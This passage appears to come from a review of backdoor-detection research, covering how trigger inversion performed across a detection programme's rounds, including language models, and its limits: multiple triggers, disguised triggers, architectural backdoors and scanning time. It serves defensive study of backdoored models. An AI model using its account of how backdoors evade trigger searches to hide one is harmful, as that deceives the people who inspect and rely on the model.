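Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds, which also covered language models, object detectors and other systems. They consider it especially successful on the larger models in the later rounds. They also describe several limits, only some of which the two priors address.

Trigger inversion usually assumes that the trigger is consistent and that its effect on the model's features is small. The topological prior adds another assumption without relaxing either of these. Inversion can also work less well when several triggers lead to the same target label. The diversity loss might help, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many triggers their search recovered from the round 4 models that contain more than one.

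An attacker may also make detection harder by making the trigger look like an ordinary feature of the data. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that some backdoors are built to resist this kind of search, and that such searches rarely address backdoors hidden in a model's architecture.

Computation time is another obstacle. In round 10, which tested object detectors, teams had ten minutes to scan each model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS averaged 50 hours. The topological loss reduces the number of iterations, but Hu and colleagues don't report their method's total time per model.

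Reese and colleagues suggest combining trigger inversion with weight analysis. A quick check of the weights would pick out suspicious models, and a trigger search would then try to confirm the suspicion. This would save computation and, unlike weight analysis alone, give inspectors a trigger they can examine and test on new images.
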